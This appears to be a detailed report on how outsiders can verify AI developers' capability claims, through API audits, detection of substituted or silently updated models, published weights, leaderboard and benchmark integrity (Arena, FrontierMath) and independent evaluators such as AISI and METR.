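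A checker should expect some failures, even from an honest developer. If the ledger's entries were as reliable as the findings that the security firms reviewed, 5.8% would be false, and 30 openings would include at least one failure 83% of the time. The checker should therefore compare the number of failures with the rate the developer claimed. At a rate of 5.8%, the checker should expect one or two failures in 30 openings, and the chance of seeing six or more is below 1%.

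## Letting outsiders run the model

A developer that publishes a proof or a list of software flaws still chooses what outsiders see. It gives up that choice when it lets them ask the model their own questions, through an API or by publishing the weights. The developer can change the service behind an API at any time, but outsiders who download the weights can keep testing the same file.

### Testing through an API

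To check a score through an API, an outsider picks a dated version of the model, fixes the prompt and settings, sends every question several times, marks the answers by a rule chosen in advance and keeps the raw text. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, tests most models on GPQA Diamond 16 times. Anthropic claimed 65% on that test for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI's runs averaged 55%, give or take three points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but could not identify the exact cause, because those who publish scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

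Gaps of that size seem to be unusual. Epoch AI also compared developers' own GPQA scores for models released between 2023 and 2025 with its reruns, and most agreed closely. This is good evidence that large developers report such scores honestly when anyone can rerun the test, but weaker evidence about scores that nobody else can check.

When a model does a long task with tools, the result also depends on the scaffold, the program that runs the model and gives it the tools. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that in Epoch AI's tests, switching scaffolds alone changed GPT-5's score on a software-repair test by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Anyone who claims a score should therefore publish the scaffold with it, because outsiders may otherwise fail to reproduce a true result.

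The service may also use undisclosed tools, such as a search engine. A tester can ask for last night's lottery numbers, and a correct answer would show that the service can search. A wrong answer would not rule out a search tool, because the service might search only for some questions. Hidden tools matter little to customers, who get the same tools, but they matter more to a rival trying to work out how strong the underlying model is.

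Some rivals can't run the test because the model isn't officially available where they work. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Real Money, Fake Models* that OpenAI does not offer direct access to its API in China, Russia or Iran, and that Anthropic forbids sales in regions it does not support. Researchers in such places often turn to unofficial resellers, which Zhang and colleagues call shadow APIs. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 research papers.

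### Which model is answering

A reseller can save money by secretly answering with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. A developer with a claim to prove may instead be tempted to serve its best model with plenty of computing time while reviewers are testing, then switch to something cheaper. Testers would be misled about the product but right that the developer has the capability, as long as the better model is its own. If the developer is secretly passing questions to a competitor's model, the results are not evidence of what its own model can do.

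Most of the research is about resellers. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints (each is one model as served by one company) at three shadow APIs. Eleven failed an identity check, and three more matched the right model but gave answers unusually far from the official ones. At two of the services, requests for GPT-5 produced answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. All three services passed the check for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own API.

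Other third-party services vary widely. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) audited ten gateways, companies that sell access to many developers' models through one account. Its test recognised 97% of answers from OpenAI's own API as GPT-5's. Nine of the gateways offered GPT-5. The test recognised at least 89% of answers as GPT-5's at five of them, but between 13% and 71% at the other four.

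Testers have several ways to detect a substituted model. In fingerprinting, the tester sends a fixed set of prompts and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. An equality test compares a batch of answers with a batch from the official service and estimates whether both could have come from the same model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses services that swap only some of their answers. The tester runs a private copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest services use different settings, but these tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, so the tester adjusts for the common shift and counts the answers that still stand out.

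| Test | What the tester needs | Share of answers swapped | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting (Zhang and colleagues) | Answers from known models | All | 95% | 3% |
| Equality test (Zhang and colleagues) | Answers from the official service | All | 81% | 5% |
| *API-TAIL*, 200 requests | The advertised model's weights | One in ten | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings | At most 7% |

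The first two rows come from a laboratory trial that tested only three kinds of swap. For the third row, Mei and colleagues measured false alarms on real services that appeared honest, but they simulated cheating by mixing substitute models' answers with answers from their own copy of the advertised model. An audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges. But an alarm does not prove fraud. One service that openly adds its own instructions to every prompt failed 79% of the short-answer audits and 99% of the long-answer ones.

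Close substitutes are much harder to catch. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested quantized copies, which a company makes by rounding off a model's weights to save memory. Classifiers trained to tell the copies' answers from the originals' were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Similar classifiers had earlier been about 98% accurate at telling different models apart. The copies also scored about as well as the originals on most benchmarks, so this kind of swap does little damage to a capability claim. It is more worrying when an audit misses the previous release of the same model. Mei and colleagues' method caught an older Qwen model, served as a substitute from its developer's own platform, in at most 7% of long-answer audits.

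Cai and colleagues also warn that a dishonest service can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. New questions that look like ordinary use are harder to recognise.

These methods help much less with a closed model on its developer's own API. The best of them requires the weights, and the other two require trusted answers from the same model, which only the developer can supply. An outsider can't confirm that the model running on launch day was the one the developer described, but can find out whether it has changed since.

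### Silent updates

For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. Each time, they recorded the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens. In the laboratory, this method could detect a single step of further training. On the live services, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models that other companies were hosting. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The companies that replied to questions about earlier suspected changes would not give details.

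The method works only where a service reveals those probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large gateway, 23% of the reachable endpoints did. Usage limits can also interfere. In September 2025, OpenAI stopped accepting requests for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, which made one-token checks impossible there.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model from its text alone. The method uses prompts after which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next one. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the likeliest token, but tiny variations in the hardware's arithmetic mean it sometimes outputs one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then outputs only one of them. Over 23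 days, the method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model twice its size. Hourly monitoring would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

Neither method shows what changed or whether the model got better or worse, and sometimes the company doesn't know either. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's servers degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone found them, and at the worst point affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A low score in those weeks would have been partly due to the bugs. Testers should repeat a failed test on another day before calling a claim false.

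### What the weights let outsiders check

Someone with the weights can run the model on a computer with no internet connection, which rules out hidden search engines, human helpers and calls to a competitor's model. The tester can count the model's parameters (the numbers in its weights) and measure its speed on named hardware. Anyone can repeat a disputed test years later, and questions written after the release cannot have been in the training data. Even an unfriendly government can run the tests on its own machines, as American officials have done with Chinese models.

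Outsiders can also train the model further. This matters most for claims that a model *cannot* do something dangerous, because a little extra training may bring out an ability that the developer had trained the model not to show. If several skilled teams try this and the ability doesn't appear, that is much stronger evidence for the claim than refusals through an API could be.

Large models are expensive to run, however. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of eight 80-gigabyte chips. Many testers therefore rent access from a hosting company, which raises the same doubts as other APIs. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, bugs and instabilities at such companies are the largest source of errors in evaluations. But because the weights are public, a tester can compare several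 hosts, or audit one with Mei and colleagues' method.

### Reflection 70B

In early September 2024 Matt Shumer, the chief executive of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, which he called the best open-weight model in the world and said he had built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. On 7 September the testing firm Artificial Analysis posted its own result for the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. OODA Loop's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of 'fraud'* reports that Reflection 70B scored the same as the older Llama 3 70B and well below Llama 3.1 70B, the model it was supposed to improve on.

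Shumer replied that something had gone wrong when he uploaded the weights to the sharing site Hugging Face, as The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports. He also gave some testers access to a private API. Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false* reports that Artificial Analysis could not match his results through the API either. A better score would not have confirmed his claims, because testers could not see which model the API was running.

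About a month later Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem and said he had reproduced all but two of the original scores. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* describes two objections. Yuchen Jin, whose company had helped host the model, said Chaudhary's own data showed changes on at least four benchmarks. A Reddit user pointed out that Chaudhary had had a month to train a new model that fitted his account.

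The second objection is not evidence that he did so, but Shumer could have prevented it by publishing a hash of the weights with his announcement. Anyone could then have checked whether the uploaded file, or Chaudhary's later one, was the model he had tested. This would also have shown within minutes whether the upload had really gone wrong.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

Published weights don't confirm what data a model was trained on or how much the training cost. They also don't show whether the developer trained on a competitor's outputs or kept back a stronger model. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that DeepSeek improved V3 using a model from its R1 series, which the company did not introduce until January 2025, according to *LLMs4All* (2025). Outsiders knew about the unreleased model because DeepSeek disclosed it.

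Outsiders can at least check whether a stated cost is plausible. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It reported training on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only a small part of the network, so only 37 billion of its parameters are active at a time. The check has three steps:

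1. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. That gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
2. At 3,600 seconds an hour, 2.788 million hours is about 1.0 × 10¹⁰ seconds of chip time.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 330 trillion operations a second for each chip.

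The hardware can reach the claimed speed. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for export to China. It has slower links between chips but the same peak speed, about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for part of the work. The claimed speed is a third of the 16-bit peak, which is ordinary for a large training run.

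A comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supports the same conclusion. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that training Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times DeepSeek's figure. Llama also uses 11 times as many parameters for each token, all 405 billion of them, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. DeepSeek's saving in chip-hours therefore doesn't require a secret technique, since a model with so few active parameters should need about that much less computation to train.

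The arithmetic would have exposed a large exaggeration. If DeepSeek had claimed 500,000 chip-hours, each chip would have had to sustain about 1,800 trillion operations a second, more than 90% of its 8-bit peak, which is not credible for a run of this size. But if the company had really used twice as many tokens and chip-hours as it reported, the calculated speed would still be 330 trillion. The only input outsiders can confirm is the number of active parameters, 37 billion, which they can get from the weights. For the number of tokens, the chip-hours and the type of chip, they have only DeepSeek's word.

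The rental price is an assumption, and at $3 per chip-hour the same run would cost $8.4 million. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimated 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure, but put the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumed a lower price per chip-hour.

The $5.6 million also covers much less than many readers assumed. It excludes salaries, earlier research, and experiments with designs, methods and data. DeepSeek listed only 5,000 chip-hours for everything after the main training and an extension that let the model handle longer texts, so the figure presumably leaves out the work of building the R1-series model too. *LLMs4All* compares it with estimates of $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4, which is fair only if those estimates also cover just the final run. DeepSeek's figure is best read as the cost of repeating that run for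 someone who already knows how to do it, and a rival trying to catch up would need to budget far more.

### Choosing between an API and the weights

If the claim is about what customers can get done, API access is enough to test it. Hidden tools and extra computing time don't undermine such a claim if customers will keep getting them. The developer can strengthen the claim by keeping a dated version of the model available and letting testers write their own questions.

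Outsiders need the weights to check a claim about efficiency. If a developer says that a model small enough for one chip can match much larger ones, outsiders using an API can't tell how many chips it runs on. Releasing the weights is also better than offering an API when the people the developer wants to convince can't buy access, or suspect that the service runs a competitor's model. Neither the weights nor an API is enough to check a claim about training cost or training data. For that, the developer would have to open its records to somebody.

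Publishing a model's weights is a poor way to prove a lead because it gives much of the lead away, and API access can usually prove the model's strength nearly as well.

A developer could also use both, at different times. It could open an API and publish a hash of the weights at launch, then release the weights a year or two later, when they had lost most of their commercial value. Outsiders could then check the released file against the hash. If they had saved a few hundred API answers from launch day, they could also use Mei and colleagues' test to see whether the released model had produced them. Nobody seems to have tried this yet. The test would probably miss a substitution by a closely related model, but it should detect a service that had been returning answers from a competitor's model.

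## Leaderboards and benchmark scores

Most people who compare AI models look at a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by test score or users' votes, instead of testing the models themselves. First place on a leaderboard is better evidence than a developer's announcement if someone other than the developer set the questions, ran the model and marked the answers, but the developer often does one of these jobs itself.

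### What each kind of ranking prevents

Many leaderboards use a fixed set of public questions with an answer key. A developer can't swap in easier questions or mark its answers generously, because anyone can download the test and repeat it. But a developer that runs the test itself still chooses the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. Reiter (2025), in *Good leaderboards gamed*, reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects, and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. OpenAI had changed the set-up, which Reiter thought might be justifiable, but the changes made its score useless for comparing o1 with other systems. A leaderboard's organiser can prevent this by running every model under the same settings, but can't stop developers from training on questions that are already public.

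Some organisers therefore keep the questions secret as well as running the models. As long as the questions stay secret, a developer can't study the test in advance or tune the settings to it.

Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by visitors' votes instead of an answer key. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count toward the ranking. Developers can't memorise the questions, since visitors keep writing new ones, and they can't choose the judges. But the votes measure what people like, which may include wrong answers written in a cheerful tone.

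Arena converts votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from contests between pairs. On Arena's scale, if models A and B have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, the chance that a voter prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400)).

Arena's software computes the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. A win over a strong model therefore raises a rating more than a win over a weak one. The method can also rank two models that were never compared directly, if a chain of shared opponents connects them.

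On Arena, a 100-point lead over another model means winning about 64% of the votes between the two. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of Arena's rankings, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on 23 November with 1527 points and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 22nd with 1488. With that 39-point lead, Gemini would win only about 56% of votes against Kimi. Places 7 to 10 were within two points of each other, so a tiny bias could move a model several places.

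### The best of 27

Arena let developers test unreleased models under code names and publish only the score of the version they chose to release, which Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified as a source of bias in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They analysed two million Arena votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it launched its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for images. Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. Singh and colleagues found none from academic laboratories.

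Suppose a developer enters 27 copies of the same model, all with a true rating of 1400. Their measured ratings will average about 1400, but luck will typically put the highest two standard errors above that. If the developer publishes only the highest rating, it gains those points without improving the model. Ignoring ties, the standard error of a rating after *n* votes against evenly matched opponents is about 347/√*n* points.

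| Identical versions tested | Expected gain of the best, in standard errors | Gain after 1,000 votes each | Gain after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the table's 14. It adds that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. If a model's first 3,000 votes overrate it by 13 points through luck and it then collects 27,000 new votes, about 1.3 points of the excess remain. That is negligible as a measure of ability, but in November it could still have decided which model ranked seventh.

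Singh and colleagues had suggested a much larger effect, but their figures conflict. In a summary of their simulation, testing ten versions adds about 100 points, but in the detailed text, testing 20 adds about 50. LMArena objected that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. The objection is fair, but real versions do vary. If their true ratings had a standard deviation of 11 points and each had 1,000 votes, the highest measured rating among 27 versions would be about 31 points above the average. Roughly half of that would be luck, and the rest would be a real advantage with Arena's voters that would last if the developer released that version.

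Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between their scores is within ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer exploits this noise by publishing only its best score.

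The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that it tested nine such models for Cohere, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, and some had submitted its models to the leaderboard, as the paper discloses. Even if the policy is open to every developer, it most benefits companies that know about it and have dozens of versions to test.

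Private testing also gives developers more of the users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models had received 29.7% between them. They also trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of Arena data. When the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the ArenaHard and Arena rankings, but that correlation might not hold for a model trained on this kind of question. The experiment shows that training on Arena data improves results on Arena-style questions, but the effect on real voters may be smaller.

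### Meta's Llama 4 entry

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena rating of 1417. This put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. A news report in the AI Incident Database says Meta's fine print described this version as "optimized for conversationality". Users who downloaded the released model noticed it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard entry.

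LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised. It published more than 2,000 of the contests (Willison, 2025) and added the released model to the ranking, where it came well behind the leaders. In Meta's defence, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry as one. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports.

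The score of 1417 accurately measured what voters thought of the experimental version, but Meta announced it in a way that encouraged readers to apply it to a different model.

### Testing for contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates its score. It can happen by accident when people post test questions on the web. A developer can search its training data for the questions, but a search for exact wording will miss paraphrases and translations. Outsiders usually have to infer contamination from how the model performs.

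Comparing a model's scores on old and new questions can help detect contamination, which means the model saw the test questions in training. If a model gets 90% on last year's contest and 70% on this year's, and human contestants found the two equally hard, the model has probably seen last year's questions. Balunovic and colleagues used new mathematics contests partly for this reason, and found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME.

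A tester with access to a model's word probabilities can also use the order of a benchmark's questions to check whether the model was trained on them. If the order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should be no more likely to give the highest probability to the published order than to any other. The tester calculates the probability the model gives to the whole file in its published order, then repeats the calculation for 99 random orders. By luck alone, the published order would be the most probable of the 100 only 1% of the time. But most closed services don't provide the necessary probabilities, and a developer can defeat the check by shuffling the questions before training.

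Neither method detects when a developer has raised its model's score by training it on thousands of practice questions in the style of the test. A developer could similarly lower its loss figure by training on similar code.

Keeping the questions secret makes most of this checking unnecessary, but outsiders then have to trust the organiser about whether the questions are fair, whether the answer key is right and who has a copy. Secret questions can also leak during testing, because the developer of a closed model could save the questions the organiser sends to the model.

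### FrontierMath and o3

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The problems were kept unpublished to stop AI companies from training on them, according to an Ars Technica article from that month quoted in the forum discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had scored about 25%, compared with only 2% for earlier models.

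Few readers knew that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had most of the answers. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to all the problems and solutions, except that it would receive only the problems for a planned set of 50. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the partnership and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. When Epoch AI first disclosed the partnership, it did not explain how much OpenAI could see. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know either. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI acknowledged that the organization should have negotiated harder for openness.

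In December, the protection against cheating was mostly a promise. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. The 50 withheld solutions were not yet a safeguard because, as *bruce's Shortform* points out, Epoch AI was still preparing that set in January 2025.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI ran it on FrontierMath and got about 10%. The two results came from 180 and 290 problems, and a gap of 15 points on samples of that size is about twice the margin of error, so chance alone can't explain it. There are several innocent explanations:

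- OpenAI may have given the model more computing time or a better scaffold.
- The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty. FrontierMath ranged from problems at the level of a school olympiad to research mathematics.
- The models were different. OpenAI said that it had adjusted the released o3 for speed and everyday use.

OpenAI's chart in December had also shown a lower figure for o3, close to Epoch AI's result, but the headlines were about the 25%.

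The gap is not good evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers. If it had, the released model would probably have memorized some of them and scored well on Epoch AI's test too, since OpenAI had most of those solutions. A better check is to compare a model's score on the withheld problems with its score on the rest. With only 50 withheld problems, this comparison could reveal an unfair advantage of 15 points but would probably miss a 5-point advantage.

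Secrecy also made mistakes harder to find. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that an audit had addressed critical errors in 42% of the problems. Every model scored higher after the corrections, so published scores had been too low for a year and a half, though the ranking changed little. If the problems had been public, mathematicians could have found many of the errors sooner, but developers could also have trained on them.

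### How rankings work in 2026

Leading rankings have moved toward secret questions. In September the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index because the best models had nearly reached the maximum score. It also gave more weight to withheld tests "to prevent gaming". Since October, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), 60% of the index has been based on private questions or withheld answers. The firm runs all the models itself, with standard settings that it publishes.

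In the October version, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The new tests may have exposed models that developers had tuned to public questions, or they may cover work at which open-weight models are weaker, such as long tasks with tools. Outsiders can't easily tell which without seeing the questions. One of the private tests, which carries 15% of the total weight, comes from Cognition, a company that sells an AI coding agent. Readers therefore have to trust Cognition as well as Artificial Analysis.

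Arena still allows private testing but has tightened its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a developer that wants a score at launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. This rule addresses the Llama 4 problem. Arena also marks the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive, which removes most of the effect of luck when a developer picks the best-scoring of many versions.

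Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the score of every version tested and to cap the number of versions at, for example, three per developer. Arena still reports the results of private tests only to the developer and sets no fixed limit on the number of versions, so readers can't see how many a developer discarded. Arena also sells evaluations to the developers it ranks, and IT之家 reports that Arena's annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June.

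Epoch AI now states on its benchmark page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI has published 12 of the 338 problems, records of models' attempts at them, and its prompt and code. Outsiders can use these to check the procedure but not the score.

In September Epoch AI also introduced a test that needs no secrecy. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems, all written in Lean, that mathematicians had not solved as of August. A model has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget. There is no answer key to leak, and Lean checks the proofs, so outsiders need to trust Epoch AI only about the wording of the problems and whether the model kept to its budget. But each problem is useful only until someone publishes a solution, because later models may have seen the solution in training.

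## Evaluators with private access

An evaluator with private access can vouch for an unreleased model while the weights, the training methods and often the evidence stay secret. Outsiders then have to trust the evaluator, and the developer usually chooses the evaluator and decides what it sees.

### Who pays the certifier

In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), the economist Alessandro Lizzeri studied a certifier, a body that inspects something and vouches for it. His certifier has no competitors, sets its own fee and decides in advance how much of what it learns to publish. He found that it may publish almost nothing and still make a large profit.

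The earlier example shows why. In it, developers' strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each developer wants the rival's estimate of its strength to be high. Suppose the certifier publishes every customer's exact strength and charges 0.25. Developers above 0.5 pay, and the rest stay silent and get an estimate of 0.25. The certifier earns an average of 0.125 per developer, the most any fee would earn. Now suppose it publishes only the word "certified" and gives it to anyone who pays. If the rival assumes that a developer without the certificate has a strength of 0, every developer will pay up to 0.5, the average strength of the certified group. A fee of 0.5 then earns the certifier four times as much, and the rival learns nothing about any developer's strength.

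A launch document that mentions outside testing but gives no result is close to this kind of certificate. Lizzeri also showed that competition can lead certifiers to publish everything they find, because strong developers prefer a certifier that distinguishes them from average developers.

Competition causes a different problem if the developer can see the reports before deciding which to publish. Suppose a weak model has a 20% chance of getting a favourable report from an honest evaluator through luck. A developer that commissions three reports has a 49% chance of getting at least one favourable one to publish. Evaluators can prevent this by announcing each test before they run it, or by insisting on the right to publish whatever they find.

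The bond market offers some evidence on whether it matters who pays the evaluator. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared bonds that both agencies had rated. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until 1974, when it too began charging issuers. Its ratings then rose, and the gap disappeared.

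The AI evaluator METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although developers give it access and free use of their models.

### The British tests of Mythos Preview

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used its own tasks to test Mythos Preview, so its results don't depend on the unfixed software flaws that Anthropic kept secret. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

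In "capture the flag" tasks, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI ran the harder tasks five times per model, with up to 50 million tokens per run. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The other test, "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

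Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can complete the attack, but its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% range). The rate also depends on the token budget. The model was still improving when it reached the limit, and AISI expects a larger budget would have raised its scores.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had got it inside, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The test networks had no defenders and few of the defensive tools that companies often use, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system called "Cooling Tower", but it got stuck in the ordinary office network that leads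 to the industrial equipment. The failure is therefore little evidence either way about whether it could attack the equipment itself.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had also given to its partners. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, this version finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. If the two versions were equally good at "The Last Ones", chance would produce a gap of three successes more than a third of the time. Even so, anyone who cites an AISI result for "Mythos Preview" needs to say which version AISI tested.

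The security company XBOW ran its own tests with ten experts. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and that XBOW called Mythos Preview a major advance. XBOW also found that giving OpenAI's GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. XBOW and AISI used different tests and had different interests, so their agreement that Mythos Preview is strong is better evidence than either report alone. XBOW's comparison with GPT-5.5 suggests that Anthropic's lead was smaller than AISI's headline figures imply.

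### Two gold-medal claims

An evaluator can also mark a model's answers without running the model. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal.

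OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's proofs and required them to agree. Google DeepMind submitted its proofs to the olympiad's coordinators, who marked them by the official scheme and confirmed the score. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that nobody could claim a medal without marking by that scheme, which was not public. The objection had some merit because OpenAI's score had no points to spare, and a grader who knows the scheme might take off a point for a gap that another grader would forgive.

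But OpenAI published its proofs, so any mathematician could regrade them without trusting the three medallists. The difference between a score of 34 and 35 also matters far more for the medal than for judging the model.

The official marking did not resolve a larger doubt about how the proofs were produced. The olympiad's organisers said they could not confirm how much computing the companies had used or whether people had helped. They had checked the proofs, as Lean later did for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, but had not watched a model produce them. AISI ran Mythos Preview itself, so it had much better evidence that the model was doing the work.

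### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors.

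Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in certain categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic decides what falls into these categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an assessment METR published on 5 November of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave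 estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR disclosed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than the one described in October. Because of the redactions, a rival learns that METR believes progress has roughly doubled in speed, but can't follow most of the reasoning.

Private access let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. In August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that, in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but readers without private access could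 not have known how close the estimate was to two.

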